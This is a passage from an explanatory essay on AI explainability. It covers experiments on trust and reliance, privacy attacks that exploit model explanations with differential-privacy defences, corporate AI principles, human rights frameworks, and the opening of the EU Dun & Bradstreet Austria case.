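If reliability is what matters, an AI could state how reliable it is instead of explaining its reasoning. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 272 American adults, who judged whether people in California earned more than $80,000 a year. After ten practice cases, they judged 40 more, learning the correct answer each time. The AI was right 80% of the time.

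The researchers compared a statement of the AI's overall accuracy with two kinds of information about the case at hand: the AI's confidence and its accuracy for similar people. To calculate that accuracy, they trained a second, readable model to predict where the AI would make mistakes. This model sorted people into groups, and participants saw how often the AI was right about the relevant group.

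| Help from the AI | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 78.0% |
| Its answer | 79.0% |
| Its answer and the statement that it is 80% accurate | 79.6% |
| Its answer and its confidence in this case | 82.5% |
| Its answer and its accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without AI. Hearing that the AI was 80% accurate raised the odds that people would follow it by about a third, whether it was right or wrong, though the increase for wrong answers was not statistically significant. A single accuracy figure for the whole system makes people rely on it more without helping them judge when they shouldn't.

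*Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), by members of the same team and a colleague at a Los Angeles hospital, applies these results to physicians. It recommends providing information about the AI's past performance on similar cases and calls this especially valuable when the AI is wrong but confident. The original results don't support that claim. In those cases, people who saw the AI's accuracy on similar people had nearly twice the odds of following its wrong answer as people who saw the answer alone. People who saw confidence scores had 2.8 times the odds, but the difference between the two kinds of information was not significant.

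The information did help when the AI was wrong and its accuracy on similar people was low. In those cases, the odds of participants following the AI fell by about 45%. Like the probabilities that language models give for their answers, these accuracy figures help only if they are lower when the AI is wrong. The participants were members of the public estimating incomes, so it is unclear whether physicians would respond the same way.

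Participants with the more useful information made better decisions but did not report understanding the AI any better. The dermatologists, by contrast, gained trust but not accuracy.

### Students and litigants

A clinician can compare an AI's advice with a scan, but decision subjects usually see only the result and whatever the organisation tells them. In 2016, René Kizilcec published a field experiment with 103 students who had graded one another's work in an online course. An algorithm adjusted the grades to correct for biased or careless graders, and the students received different amounts of information about it.

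Students who got a lower grade than they expected trusted the system less, unless they received an explanation of how the adjustment worked. Adding more detail, including the original grades from their peers, removed this benefit. Among students whose grade matched their expectations, the amount of information did not affect trust.

The usual lesson is that designers should explain a moderate amount, which is sensible if the aim is to maintain trust. But the students with the most information may have had good reason to be less satisfied, because they could see the grades their fellow students had given them and how the algorithm had changed those grades. The experiment measured trust in the grading, not whether each grade was fair, so its results don't show whether these students were overloaded with information or had a justified objection.

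ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* describes a study of 859 British adults, whose results researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin announced in November 2026. Participants imagined that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group received an explanation of how the AI worked, another received an explanation of how it had reached its recommendation, and a third received no explanation.

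On a seven-point scale, people rated their confidence that the process was reliable at 2.82 without an explanation and 4.22 with one. Emotional trust rose from 2.72 to 3.60. The intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 among those who learned how the AI worked and to 4.33 among those who learned how it had reached its recommendation. These large changes are among the clearest evidence that explanations can raise trust. But people given an explanation still rated their trust near the middle of the scale and leaned towards appealing.

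The researchers attribute most of the effect to respect. People who received an explanation felt that the court had taken them seriously, and this feeling accounted for 61% to 72% of the relationship between explanations and trust. That would help explain why a general description of the AI reduced the intention to appeal almost as much as an explanation of the recommendation. A general description would be the same for every litigant, so it gives no one a reason to think their own ruling is correct.

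### When fewer appeals are a benefit

Fewer appeals are good for everyone if the rulings are right. Appeals cost money and delay other cases, and a person who understands why she lost can avoid paying for an appeal she would also lose. Treating people with respect also has value, whatever they do afterwards.

But appeals are also how courts find their mistakes. Suppose that 1,000 people lose their cases, that 100 of the rulings are wrong, and that explanations reduce the share of people who appeal from 50% to 40%, whether or not the ruling was correct. The courts would hear 90 fewer appeals against correct rulings and 10 fewer against wrong ones. Those ten people give up their best chance of getting the ruling changed, and they may be quite satisfied with how the court treated them.

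A better explanation might reduce appeals against correct rulings from 450 to 300 and raise appeals against wrong ones from 50 to 70, because more people could see where the AI had gone wrong. Total appeals would fall even further, from 500 to 370, but more of the errors would be discovered. A court that counted only total appeals could not tell whether its explanations were informing people or discouraging them from appealing.

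The Dublin results, as announced, don't separate correct rulings from incorrect ones, so they can't show which of these would happen. The participants also only imagined the ruling. People facing a real fine or loss of child custody might read the explanation more critically, or might appeal regardless of the explanation. To find out, a court could have independent judges review a random sample of rulings, then compare appeal rates for correct and incorrect ones, with and without explanations.

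Contesting a decision and trusting the system can conflict for a person who has received a mistaken ruling, yet the ethics principles treat both as benefits of the same explanation.

### What people say they want

When members of the public have time to weigh explanation against accuracy, their preference depends on what the AI is used for. In 2019, two citizens' juries in Coventry and Manchester, small groups of ordinary people who heard evidence from experts before giving an opinion, considered AI systems that were either more accurate or easier to explain. The jurors preferred accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to patients, but valued explanation at least as highly as accuracy for recruitment and criminal justice.

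The jurors reasoned that a wrong answer in medicine could be fatal, and that an explanation in recruitment could help a rejected candidate do better next time or help someone discover bias. These are reasons to want explanations even if explanations never affect trust. The juries were small and discussed hypothetical systems, so they show what informed people think is right, not how jurors would behave as patients or job applicants.

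The way people use AI can look quite different from what they say they require of it. Digital Health Insights, an industry publication, cites a poll by KFF, an American health research organisation, in which one in three people said they used AI for health advice. Heavier users were more likely to trust its advice. They may have come to trust AI through experience, or people who already trusted it may have used it more. Many people evidently use these systems without the kind of explanation that ethics guidelines describe, and Xu's experiment suggests that a fluent answer can easily mislead them.

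Surveys can show which explanations people would like to have, but only tests of their decisions can show whether those explanations protect them.

### Who uses explanations at work

In 2020, Bhatt and colleagues published interviews with staff at companies and other organisations. They found that most explanation tools in use helped machine learning engineers find faults, rather than serving the people affected by the model. This agrees with Afroogh and colleagues' complaint that developers have benefited most. A company can therefore truthfully say it uses explainable AI even if no customer has ever received an explanation.

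Developers at least discuss the principle of explainability. For *AI Ethics Principles in Practice*, Sanderson, Douglas and colleagues (2021) interviewed 21 scientists and engineers at CSIRO, Australia's national research agency. Transparency and explainability came up in 18 of the interviews, but contestability, people's ability to challenge an AI system's use or output, came up in only eight. The interviewees had received a list of the Australian government's eight AI principles beforehand and discussed the three or four most relevant to their work, so the counts show which principles they considered relevant, not how often they explained a decision to anyone.

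These developers sometimes talked about earning the trust of the people who supplied their data, and they relied on privacy to do so. One said of a data provider's concerns, "If I don't get that trust, they're not collaborating", and added that it didn't matter whether the concerns were correct. Some also saw a possible trade-off between privacy and explainability. An explanation that reassures a user by revealing more about the data could make the developer lose the trust of the people the data came from.

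## What explanations reveal about training data and models

When the bank refuses the loan applicant, she learns that its model rejects someone with her details. If the letter adds that 3,000 euros less debt would have been enough for approval, she also learns something about where the model's boundary between refusal and approval lies. The bank fitted that boundary to the records of past customers, so an explanation that describes it may disclose something about those customers.

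Researchers study this risk by attacking models themselves. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 25 studies in which an attacker made use of explanations. Thirteen tried to copy the model, nine tried to find out whether a particular record was in the training data, and four tried to work out private facts about a person (one study did two of these). Attackers can often do the same with predictions alone, so what matters is how much the explanation adds:

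$$\text{added leakage} = \text{success with predictions and explanations} - \text{success with predictions alone}$$

Many of the studies changed the rest of the attack at the same time, so their results don't isolate this difference.

### Was this person in the training data?

Whether someone's record is in a data set can itself be sensitive. If a bank trained a model only on customers who had missed payments, anyone who learned that a neighbour's record was in the training data would know that the neighbour had missed payments.

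Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, tested whether explanations reveal that a record was in the training data. Training tends to push a model's decision boundary away from its training records, so small changes to those records barely affect the output. Their gradient explanations therefore contain small, similar numbers, and an attacker can guess that a record with such an explanation was in the training data. Half of the records in the tests were training records, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

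The attack beat chance on neural networks trained on shopping histories and Texas hospital stays, but not on those trained on census records, diabetic patients' records or photographs. It succeeded on networks that had partly memorised their data. The Texas network correctly classified 98% of its training records but only 52% of new ones, whereas the census network correctly classified 85% of both. Combining explanations with the model's other outputs worked no better than using the single most revealing output.

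Integrated Gradients leaked slightly less than the plain gradient, and attacks on LIME and SmoothGrad never did better than guessing. The LIME result is weak evidence of safety. LIME is slow, so Shokri and colleagues tested it on networks trained on only 1,000 records, and at that size the gradient attack also failed on the shopping data. They also doubted that LIME's resistance was a good thing, because if a model has memorised its training data, an explanation that shows no sign of this omits something true about the model.

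Later attacks used LIME more successfully. According to Oksuz and colleagues, Liu and colleagues used seven explanation methods, including LIME and SHAP, to choose which parts of a photograph to alter, then watched how the model's confidence changed. They identified 2.2% to 3.7% of the training images while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of the others. But a version of the attack without explanations also did much better than older attacks, so explanations account for only part of the improvement.

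The size of the change that a counterfactual explanation says would reverse a decision can reveal whether a person's record was in the training data. If training pushes the model's decision boundary away from a record, reversing the decision takes a larger change. Pawelczyk, Lakkaraju and Neel (2022) tested this in *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Recourse*, using neural networks trained on 5,000 records each. The attacker saw one counterfactual per person. The table shows the share of training records that their more advanced attack identified while wrongly flagging 1% of other records. Guessing would identify 1%.

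| Data | Gradient search | Random search | Generative model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home-equity credit | 1.4% | 3.7% | **5.1%** |
| Census incomes | 1.6% | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| Diabetic patients | 1.1% | 1.6% | No counterfactuals found |

(The columns are three ways of finding a counterfactual.)

Most of these results are close to chance. The highest came from counterfactuals that a second model generated to look realistic. Generative models tend to produce examples close to their training data, so the training records were unusually close to their counterfactuals, which made them easier to distinguish from other records.

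### An explanation made from another customer's file

Some explanations disclose training data directly. Suppose the applicant is a vet, and the bank explains its refusal by showing her the most similar past borrower who defaulted, with the name removed.

| | Applicant | Similar past borrower |
|---|---|---|
| Occupation | Self-employed vet | Self-employed vet |
| Age | 41 | 44 |
| District | North | North |
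| Missed payments | 2 | 3 |
| Debt | 15,000 euros | 17,000 euros |
| Outcome | Refused | Defaulted |

Suppose an AI system explains its decision on a vet's loan application by showing her the record of a similar borrower. The borrower is the only other vet in the district, and the applicant knows her, so she learns about her colleague's debts, missed payments and default. If both women had been shop assistants, the description might have fitted hundreds of people. Searching for a similar case makes the problem worse, because it matches an unusual applicant with an unusual borrower, often someone she is likely to know.

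*The privacy issue of counterfactual explanations* (Goethals, Sörensen and Martens, 2022) calls this an explanation linkage attack. It can also happen with counterfactuals if the bank uses a real customer who got a loan to show the applicant what to change.

Müssener, Suntaxi and colleagues (2026) attacked seven explanation methods in *On the antagonism of explainability and privacy*. All seven let them infer whether a particular record was in the training data, and four let them extract training data. They had chosen methods whose output contains at least one unaltered value from the training data, so the result doesn't show that every explanation is unsafe. But the seven include common tools, such as a counterfactual method. They set it to return only real training records, which they say is the usual choice because it keeps the examples realistic.

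Shokri and colleagues measured how the risk varies between people. They used explanations listing the five training records that had most influenced a prediction. For each training record, they requested an explanation of the model's prediction and checked whether the list included the record itself. If it did, anyone who already had that person's details could confirm that the person was in the training data.

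| Group | Share of the data | Records revealed |
|---|---|---|
| **All diabetic patients** | **100%** | **63%** |
| Children up to 10 | 0.2% | 100% |
| Asian American patients | 0.6% | 70% |
| **Everyone in the census data** | **100%** | **21%** |
| Asian and Pacific Islander people | 3% | 40% |
| Black people | 10% | 16% |
| People aged 10 to 20 | 5% | 1% |

An unusual person's record tends to influence a model more, because the model has few similar records to learn from. The figure for children is rough, since each training set of 2,000 records included only about four children. Belonging to a small group doesn't always increase the risk. Almost all the young people in the census data had low incomes, so the model could predict their incomes from a general rule without depending on any one person's record.

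### Private facts about the person whose case it is

Explanations may also disclose facts about the person a decision is about. Duddu and Boutet (2022), in *Inferring Sensitive Attributes from Model Explanations*, tried to infer race and sex from feature attributions. They used neural networks trained on census, criminal-justice, law-school and credit-card data, and four attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients and a version of SHAP. They scored the attack by F1, which combines the share of positive guesses that are right with the share of positive cases found, and has a maximum of 1.

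| What the attacker saw | Race | Sex |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations, when the model used race and sex | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Predictions alone, when the model used them | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Explanations, when the model did not use them | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Predictions alone, when the model did not use them | 0.83 | 0.79 |

(The figures for predictions are averages over the four data sets, from an earlier attack.)

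Duddu and Boutet conclude that explanations leak more information than predictions do. Their average results support this only for models that used race and sex. When developers left race and sex out, explanations gave the attacker no clear advantage.

When the model did not use race, the attack on explanations scored between 0.92 and 0.94 on the census data, which may be little better than guessing that everyone is white. About 86% of the people in those data are white, so that guess would score 0.92 if "white" is the positive category.

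Shapley values can disclose more precise facts. In the simple credit model used earlier to compare attribution methods, each thousand euros of debt added 0.02 to the risk, and the average debt was 14,000 euros. Anyone who knows this and sees that debt contributed 0.02 to an applicant's score can calculate that she owes 15,000 euros. According to Oksuz and colleagues, Toma and Kikuchi proved that data can be recovered exactly in this way for linear models. Luo and colleagues estimated people's data from Shapley values for more complicated models, in tests that included commercial services from Google, Microsoft and IBM.

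This leak can happen even if the person wasn't in the training data. An applicant who posts her explanation online to ask for advice could reveal her finances without realising it. *Private Counterfactual Retrieval*, a 2024 paper, considers another risk, that the applicant has to disclose her details to the institution to get an explanation.

### Copying the model

Gradient explanations are especially useful for copying a model. If a model adds up weighted inputs, its gradient is the list of weights, so one explanation can reveal the whole model. Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, showed that more complicated models are vulnerable too. Their copy of a network for recognising handwritten digits needed 10 queries that returned gradients to reach 95% accuracy, compared with 1,000 that returned only predictions. For two larger networks that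 classified photographs, gradients reduced the number of queries needed only about tenfold.

SmoothGrad defeated Shokri's membership attack but gave practically no protection against model copying. An explanation method can therefore protect the people in the training data without protecting the company's model.

Counterfactuals also help attackers copy a model, because each one marks a point near the boundary between the model's decisions. Aïvodji and colleagues used 1,000 queries to build a copy that agreed with a census-income model in about 93% of cases, according to Oksuz and colleagues. Khouna and colleagues later used counterfactuals to reconstruct decision trees exactly. By contrast, LIME and SHAP values for single pixels were of little use for copying an image model.

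A copy of the model may take away the company's competitive advantage or help people manipulate its decisions. It can also affect customers' privacy, because an attacker can run further attacks on the copy without the company noticing. But an outside investigator could use a copy legitimately, for example to test whether changing an applicant's postcode changes the decision.

An interpretable model, such as a published scoring table, is designed so that people can see how it works. This doesn't necessarily expose anyone in the training data, but it doesn't guarantee their privacy either. Naretto and colleagues found that interpretable models built to imitate a black box could reveal more about who was in the training data than the black box did.

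### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one person's record can affect what an organisation releases. A randomised procedure $M$ satisfies it if, for any two data sets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one person's record, and any set of possible results $S$,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

The smaller $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) is, the stronger the privacy. The term $\delta$ allows a small exception and can be zero. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, $\delta$ is zero, and the bank would have a 10% chance of releasing a certain explanation if a borrower's record were not in the data. With her record included, the chance must be between about 9% and 11%, so an attacker who sees the explanation learns very little about whether her record is in the data.

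Pawelczyk and colleagues state what this means for membership attacks. If the method that produces counterfactuals satisfies the definition with $\delta = 0$, no attacker's average accuracy on members and non-members can exceed

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1 - e^{-\varepsilon}}{2}$$

| $\varepsilon$ | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50.5% |
| 0.1 | 54.8% |
| 1 | 81.6% |
| 3 | 97.5% |

A bank that advertises "differentially private explanations" without stating $\varepsilon$ has therefore promised very little.

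Developers usually get this protection by adding random noise, either while training the model or to the explanation itself. If they add it during training, any explanation computed from that model alone keeps the guarantee for the training data, as *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) points out. The explanation can still be faithful, but the model it describes may be less accurate. If they add noise to the explanation instead, the model stays as accurate, but the explanation describes it less faithfully.

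In the credit example, the Shapley values were 0.15 for missed payments and 0.02 for debt. If the bank added random errors of typically about 0.01 to both values, it would still give missed payments as the main reason. With errors of about 0.1, it would wrongly give debt as the main reason in nearly one letter in five.

Some methods also compare the applicant with other customers, whose records need separate protection. *Model Explanations with Differential Privacy* (Patel, Shokri and Zick, 2020) presents an algorithm for protecting these records. It looks for the smallest $\varepsilon$, and so the strongest protection, at which an explanation is still accurate. It also reuses earlier private explanations, because each new one computed from the same records weakens their protection.

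### Measured losses from noise

*Towards Explainable Federated Learning* (2026) measured the effect of noise on models that several organisations train together without pooling their data. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, a very strict privacy setting, every input's importance score fell, and the input that otherwise ranked first no longer did. The order of the inputs by SHAP value also changed. The paper still describes the overall disturbance as minor, because the inputs mostly affected the output in the same way as before. That may be good enough for an engineer studying the model in general, but not for an applicant whose letter names only the top reason.

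For explanations that take the form of rules, *Optimizing Local Explanations in Private Tree Ensembles* (2026) proposes comparing the rules produced with and without privacy protection by how many inputs they share and how far their thresholds differ. For example, noise might change "debt above 15,000 euros" to "debt above 19,000 euros". Comparing only the inputs would miss this change, but an applicant who followed the second rule might stop repaying too early.

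Altering explanations without a formal guarantee has had mixed results as a defence. *DeepLeak* (2026) tested adding noise, cutting off extreme values and hiding some of the output across 15 explanation methods. These measures reduced membership leakage by 46.5% to 95%, and the explanations lost at most 3.3% of their usefulness on average. Another study tested a simple alteration as a defence against model copying, and it changed the accuracy of the attacker's model by at most 0.65 percentage points.

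Differential privacy also has problems that a smaller $\varepsilon$ can't fix. Protecting the training data doesn't stop an applicant's Shapley values from revealing her debts, and it doesn't prevent someone from copying the model. Pawelczyk and colleagues warn that private training can also move the model's decision boundary, so people may receive advice that is costlier or harder to follow. Some people may lose more than others, because noise hides the records that would otherwise stand out. Shokri and colleagues raise the possibility that minorities will either face a higher risk of exposure or get worse explanations.

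### Coarser explanations, query limits and synthetic examples

A bank could protect the vet by giving ranges instead of exact values. Under k-anonymity, a description must fit at least k people in the data. If k is five, the bank might describe "a self-employed health professional aged 40 to 55". Goethals and colleagues found that making only the explanations k-anonymous preserved their quality better than making the whole data set k-anonymous.

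Ranges can make advice wrong, though. If the bank says that applicants with 10,000 to 14,000 euros of debt get loans, but the model approves only those below 12,000, some people who follow the advice will be refused again. *Feature-based Learning for Diverse and Privacy-Preserving Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) found that even a k of two greatly reduced the validity of counterfactuals. Ranges also can't hide what everyone in a group has in common. If all five health professionals defaulted, anyone who knows that the vet is one of them can infer that she defaulted.

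Query limits restrict how many explanations a person can get but don't change the explanations. They work best against model copying that needs thousands of queries. They do little to stop attacks that need only one counterfactual or ten gradients, and an attacker can get around them by spreading queries over several accounts. They also obstruct legitimate testing. Bilodeau and colleagues calculated that a reliable test of a model's sensitivity to its inputs could take about 20,000 runs, which a bank's security software might well wrongly flag as an attack.

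The bank could avoid showing a real customer's file by using a synthetic example, an invented borrower who resembles the applicant and would have got the loan. This would have protected the vet from direct exposure, but an invented borrower can still be very close to a real one. In Pawelczyk's tests, the generative model that produced realistic examples also had the highest leakage. A bank can reduce this risk by training the generator with differential privacy, though this makes the advice somewhat worse.

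A synthetic counterfactual seems the best of the three for a single refused applicant, because the bank can check it against the model before sending it. Explanations that contain exact numbers about her also need secure storage, since none of these measures helps if someone steals her letter.

### Do the tests exaggerate the danger?

Laboratory attackers have advantages that real ones may lack. They often know how the developers trained the model and have similar data of their own. Many of the models they attack have memorised their training data, which a careful developer tries to prevent. Few loan applicants receive a gradient, and most will get a single letter rather than unlimited explanations. Shokri and colleagues described their work as a proof of concept that would face practical hurdles outside the laboratory.

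The usual tests also include an unrealistically high share of members. In the strongest result in Pawelczyk's table, the attack identified 5.1% of training records and wrongly flagged 1% of others. Among 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, it would flag 51 members and 10 others, so 84% of the records it flagged would be members. But if an attacker had a list of 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 were in the training data, the attack would flag 51 members and 990 others, so only about 5% of the people flagged would be members.

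These are good reasons to doubt that a short letter with one synthetic counterfactual puts many past customers at risk. They are much weaker for explanations that show real records, because a reader with some knowledge of the neighbourhood can identify people without a statistical attack. The tests on commercial services also show that Shapley values can leak information outside the laboratory.

Average results can also understate the danger. An attack that identifies a few people with near certainty and guesses about everyone else will look harmless on average. Oksuz and colleagues therefore recommend reporting how many members an attack finds at a very low rate of false positives, and how the results vary between records. They also note that there is little mature research on text and language models, so the findings on tables and images can't establish that a chatbot's explanations are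 safe.

A bank could test how much its own explanations reveal by running the same attack with and without them before release. It would need to report the results separately for unusual customers. In Shokri's hospital data, the explanations revealed every young child's record, but these children were only 0.2% of the patients, so protecting all of them would have barely changed the average.

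## What company principles and the law require when explanation meets privacy and human rights

A bank that has measured how much its explanations reveal still has to decide how much is acceptable, and whether a refused applicant's interest in an explanation outweighs a past borrower's interest in privacy. Many companies have promised in their published AI principles to respect both interests, and some have also promised to respect human rights. These promises are voluntary, but in the European Union, data protection law and the AI Act give people legal rights to an explanation.

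### What companies promise

*Companies Committed to Responsible AI* (De Laat, 2021) identifies 24 companies, mostly American and European, that build their own AI and have publicly committed to principles for it. De Laat excluded Chinese companies and those that publish mainly in languages other than English. Nineteen of the 24 had their own principles. The other five, including Amazon, Apple and Facebook, had only joined the Partnership on AI, whose members promise to try to uphold a shared set of tenets.

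Of the 19 companies with their own principles, 18 promised transparency or explainability. All 13 that promised privacy were among these 18, so each could face a conflict between the two promises. Eight of the 19 mentioned human rights. The table gives de Laat's record of what six of them promised in early 2021.

| Company | Explanation | Privacy | Human rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Relevant explanations | Privacy | No AI that contravenes human rights |
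| IBM | Transparency, explainability | Data privacy | Not mentioned |
| Microsoft | Transparency, intelligibility | Data privacy and security | Not mentioned |
| Deutsche Telekom | Transparency, no black boxes | Data privacy | Not mentioned |
| SAP | Transparency | Data protection, privacy | Respect for human rights |
| Telefónica | Transparency, explainability | Privacy | Respect for human rights |

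(De Laat left out general codes of conduct, so a company may have made human rights commitments elsewhere.)

The companies list similar principles but promise different things. Taken literally, "no black boxes" would stop Deutsche Telekom from using a complicated neural network even with a good post-hoc explanation. Google could have met its promise of "relevant explanations" with a sentence or two. SAP's "transparency" might mean only telling people that AI is in use. De Laat similarly asks whether companies mean to explain how a system produced its predictions, which inputs mattered or what would have changed the result. None of the entries in his table indicates which promise takes priority if an explanation would expose someone's data.

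De Laat also asked whether the companies acted on their principles, and concluded that about three of the largest had taken valuable steps, mainly by developing and releasing software tools for others to use. He found that the charge of "ethics washing" (adopting the appearance of ethics out of self-interest) did not apply to these companies. Their work is evidence of real effort, even if such tools mainly serve engineers. About ten companies also said governments urgently needed to regulate AI, and most of them wanted the rules to focus on high-risk uses.

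Companies can withdraw voluntary promises. In its original 2018 AI principles, Google promised that its AI systems would provide opportunities for feedback, "relevant explanations" and appeal. In February 2025, it replaced them with principles that call for human oversight, due diligence and feedback mechanisms and still refer to privacy and human rights, but do not mention explanations or appeal. The change doesn't show that Google's products now provide less explanation, but people who had relied on the earlier promise could not stop Google from withdrawing it.

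More recent figures suggest that most large technology companies have made no such promises at all. The World Benchmarking Alliance's *Tech sector progress on AI accountability threatens to stall* assessed 200 companies. The alliance, a non-profit organisation that ranks companies on their social and environmental conduct, found the following:

| What the company had made public | Companies out of 200 |
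|---|---|
| AI principles | 77 |
| Respect for human rights as part of those principles | 41 |
| A commitment to a regional or international AI framework | 38 |
| An explanation of how it governs AI internally | 24 |
| Proof of a comprehensive human rights impact assessment of its AI | 0 |

A human rights impact assessment examines whom a product could harm, how badly, and what the company should do about it. No company had publicly shown that it carried out a suitable one. Microsoft came closest, with an assessment it had commissioned of technology licensed to law enforcement agencies. Some companies said they had carried out suitable assessments but rarely published the scope or results, so the lack of public proof does not necessarily mean that no assessments took place. Growth in published principles has also slowed, with nine companies reporting theirs for the first time in 2025, compared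 with 19 the year before.

A company that assessed how its explanations affect human rights would have to consider the refused applicant and the past borrower together. Unless the company publishes its assessment, neither can tell whether it considered them both.

### Where the promises collide

Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues (2019), in *The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics*, argued that conflicts of this kind are inevitable and that the field should study them directly. They define a tension as a conflict between important values or goals in which achieving one appears to require giving up the other. In a strict trade-off, more of one always means less of the other. They think many tensions in AI instead come from current technology or social arrangements, and that better methods might remove them.

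Whittlestone and colleagues give the example of a committee of Britain's House of Lords, which stated that nobody should deploy an AI system that could substantially affect a person's life unless the system can generate "a full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. They point out that some systems diagnose diseases more accurately than doctors but may be unable to meet this standard, so a hospital that obeyed the rule might lose patients it could have saved. They warn that principles can look like the result of a serious debate when the people who wrote them have only postponed that debate.

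A company can often explain a decision without revealing other people's data. The bank could have shown the vet's colleague an invented borrower instead of the vet's file. This is harder when an applicant wants to check whether the bank treats people like her consistently, because she needs some information about those people.

Companies also refuse to give explanations in order to protect trade secrets. This interest is legitimate, since attackers can use explanations to copy a model, but a letter explaining a decision to one applicant is unlikely to reveal much. Companies also have reasons to exaggerate the danger, because secrecy protects them from criticism as well as from competitors, so they should not be the only judges of their own claims.

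Security comes closer to a strict trade-off. Suppose a bank blocks a payment because it was the fifth transfer to a new account within an hour. If the bank discloses this reason, an honest customer can explain that she was paying her builders, but a thief will know to stop at four transfers, and the bank doesn't know which of them is asking. It could give customers only a general reason and let an independent reviewer see the details, but the honest customer would then have to trust the reviewer.

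A company can also offer an explanation in place of a remedy. A letter about how the model works costs little, whereas reopening a case takes staff time and may cost the company money. In the Dublin study of imagined court rulings, even a general explanation made people less inclined to appeal. If the applicant learns that her postcode decided her case, the explanation may not help her unless it leads to someone with the authority to review the case and change the result.

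Whittlestone and colleagues' approach would make a company write these conflicts down, which improves on a list of values, but it leaves open who should resolve them. In three of the four cases, the company is a party to the dispute, with its own secrets, costs or security at stake.

### Human rights as the baseline

In a report for the British research institute Chatham House (2023), Jones argued that human rights law should be the baseline for governing AI, and that developers and governments have wrongly overlooked it. She cited Fjeld and colleagues' review of 36 sets of AI principles, which found that only 23 referred to international human rights and five used them as a framework.

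Jones thinks ethics can prepare the way for regulation and supplement it, but she objects to treating it as a substitute. Ethics is a branch of philosophy with many versions, so companies can't be sure what it requires and the public can't easily hold them to it. Courts don't award remedies for breaches of ethical principles. A focus on ethics may also weaken the demand for binding rules. Human rights, by contrast, have texts that governments have already agreed on, decades of interpretation, and institutions that can hear complaints.

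She compares today's support for AI ethics with support for human rights in the 1940s, when many people favoured the idea without agreeing on what it meant. Reaching agreement took worldwide consultation, expert advice and political compromise. She sees no evidence that agreeing on AI ethics would be any easier if negotiators started again without the human rights framework.

Defenders of voluntary principles can reply that these principles can apply where law does not. A company can promise explanations in countries without data protection laws, or for decisions too minor for a court to consider. It can also respond to a new risk within weeks, while legislation takes years. The European Commission's expert group published its ethics guidelines in 2019, five years before the EU's AI Act became law. Jones can accept most of this, because she argues that ethics should precede and supplement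 regulation. These arguments count against relying on law alone, but they don't justify using voluntary principles where people already have rights.

A stronger reply is that human rights also conflict. The applicant's right to challenge a decision and the vet's right to privacy are both human rights, so adopting the framework doesn't end the disagreement between them. The framework does add a way to resolve it. Judges decide whether a limit on one right is necessary and proportionate to protect another, and their decision binds the parties.

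Jones also suggests that companies that consider human rights from the outset may win customers' trust. This is a prediction about people's attitudes, like the ethics guidelines' predictions about explanation, and it would need its own evidence, though her main argument doesn't depend on it.

### What the UN Guiding Principles ask of companies

Governments have the main duties under international human rights law, and many developers assume that it has little to do with companies. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council unanimously endorsed in 2011, address this gap. According to Jones, they have two main requirements:

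- Governments must take reasonable steps to ensure that companies respect human rights.
- Companies have a responsibility to respect human rights wherever they operate, including by looking for possible harms and assessing their impact.

The Guiding Principles give companies a more definite task than a promise of transparency does, but they are not a treaty, so a refused applicant can't sue a bank for breaching them. *Ten Insights From Other Domains That Inform Responsible AI Frameworks* (Allison-Hope, Kelley and colleagues, 2025), whose authors include several Google employees, recommends the Principles as a foundation for managing the risks of AI. It describes three criteria for judging how severe a harm is: how many people it affects (scope), how grave it is (scale), and whether anyone can put it right (remediability).

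Applied to the bank, the criteria might produce an assessment like this:

| Criterion | Showing applicants real borrowers' files | Refusing applicants without an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The borrowers whose files the bank uses | Every refused applicant |
| Scale | Neighbours or colleagues may learn of a default | Mistaken refusals may go unchallenged |
| Remediability | Nobody can make a reader forget | The bank can explain and reconsider later, though perhaps too late for a house purchase |

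The number of people affected is a reason to give explanations, but a disclosure is hard to repair, which is a reason to protect the borrowers. The criteria therefore don't settle the conflict by themselves. They rule out some lazy answers, such as ignoring the vet because she is only one person, and give the bank reason to look for explanations that reduce both harms.

Allison-Hope and colleagues regret that the EU's AI Act doesn't refer to the Guiding Principles, because companies may use inconsistent methods to assess risks. They prefer the OECD's AI principles, whose 2024 revision refers directly to the OECD's own standards for responsible business. Their proposal is about what companies should do, and the World Benchmarking Alliance's result of zero shows how little evidence there is that companies already do it.

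### A refused phone contract worth ten euros a month

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) goes further than any of these texts because people can enforce it. Article 22 generally gives people the right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that affect them legally or in a similarly significant way. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract or based on the person's explicit consent. In those two cases, the organisation must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) also entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

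Lawyers argued for years about whether this phrase created a right to an explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) answered on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

The case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, known in the judgment as CK, a contract costing ten euros a month. The operator relied on an automated assessment by the credit assessment company Dun & Bradstreet, which indicated that she couldn't afford it. CK complained to Austria's data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic behind its assessment. Dun & Bradstreet went to court, arguing that it had told her enough and that the rest was a trade secret.

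In October 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled against Dun & Bradstreet. The company had given CK a score and told her that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", but she couldn't tell from this how it had arrived at the score. The company provided nothing more after the ruling. When CK asked the City of Vienna to enforce the ruling, the city refused, saying the company had already done enough. She then took the city to Vienna's Administrative Court.

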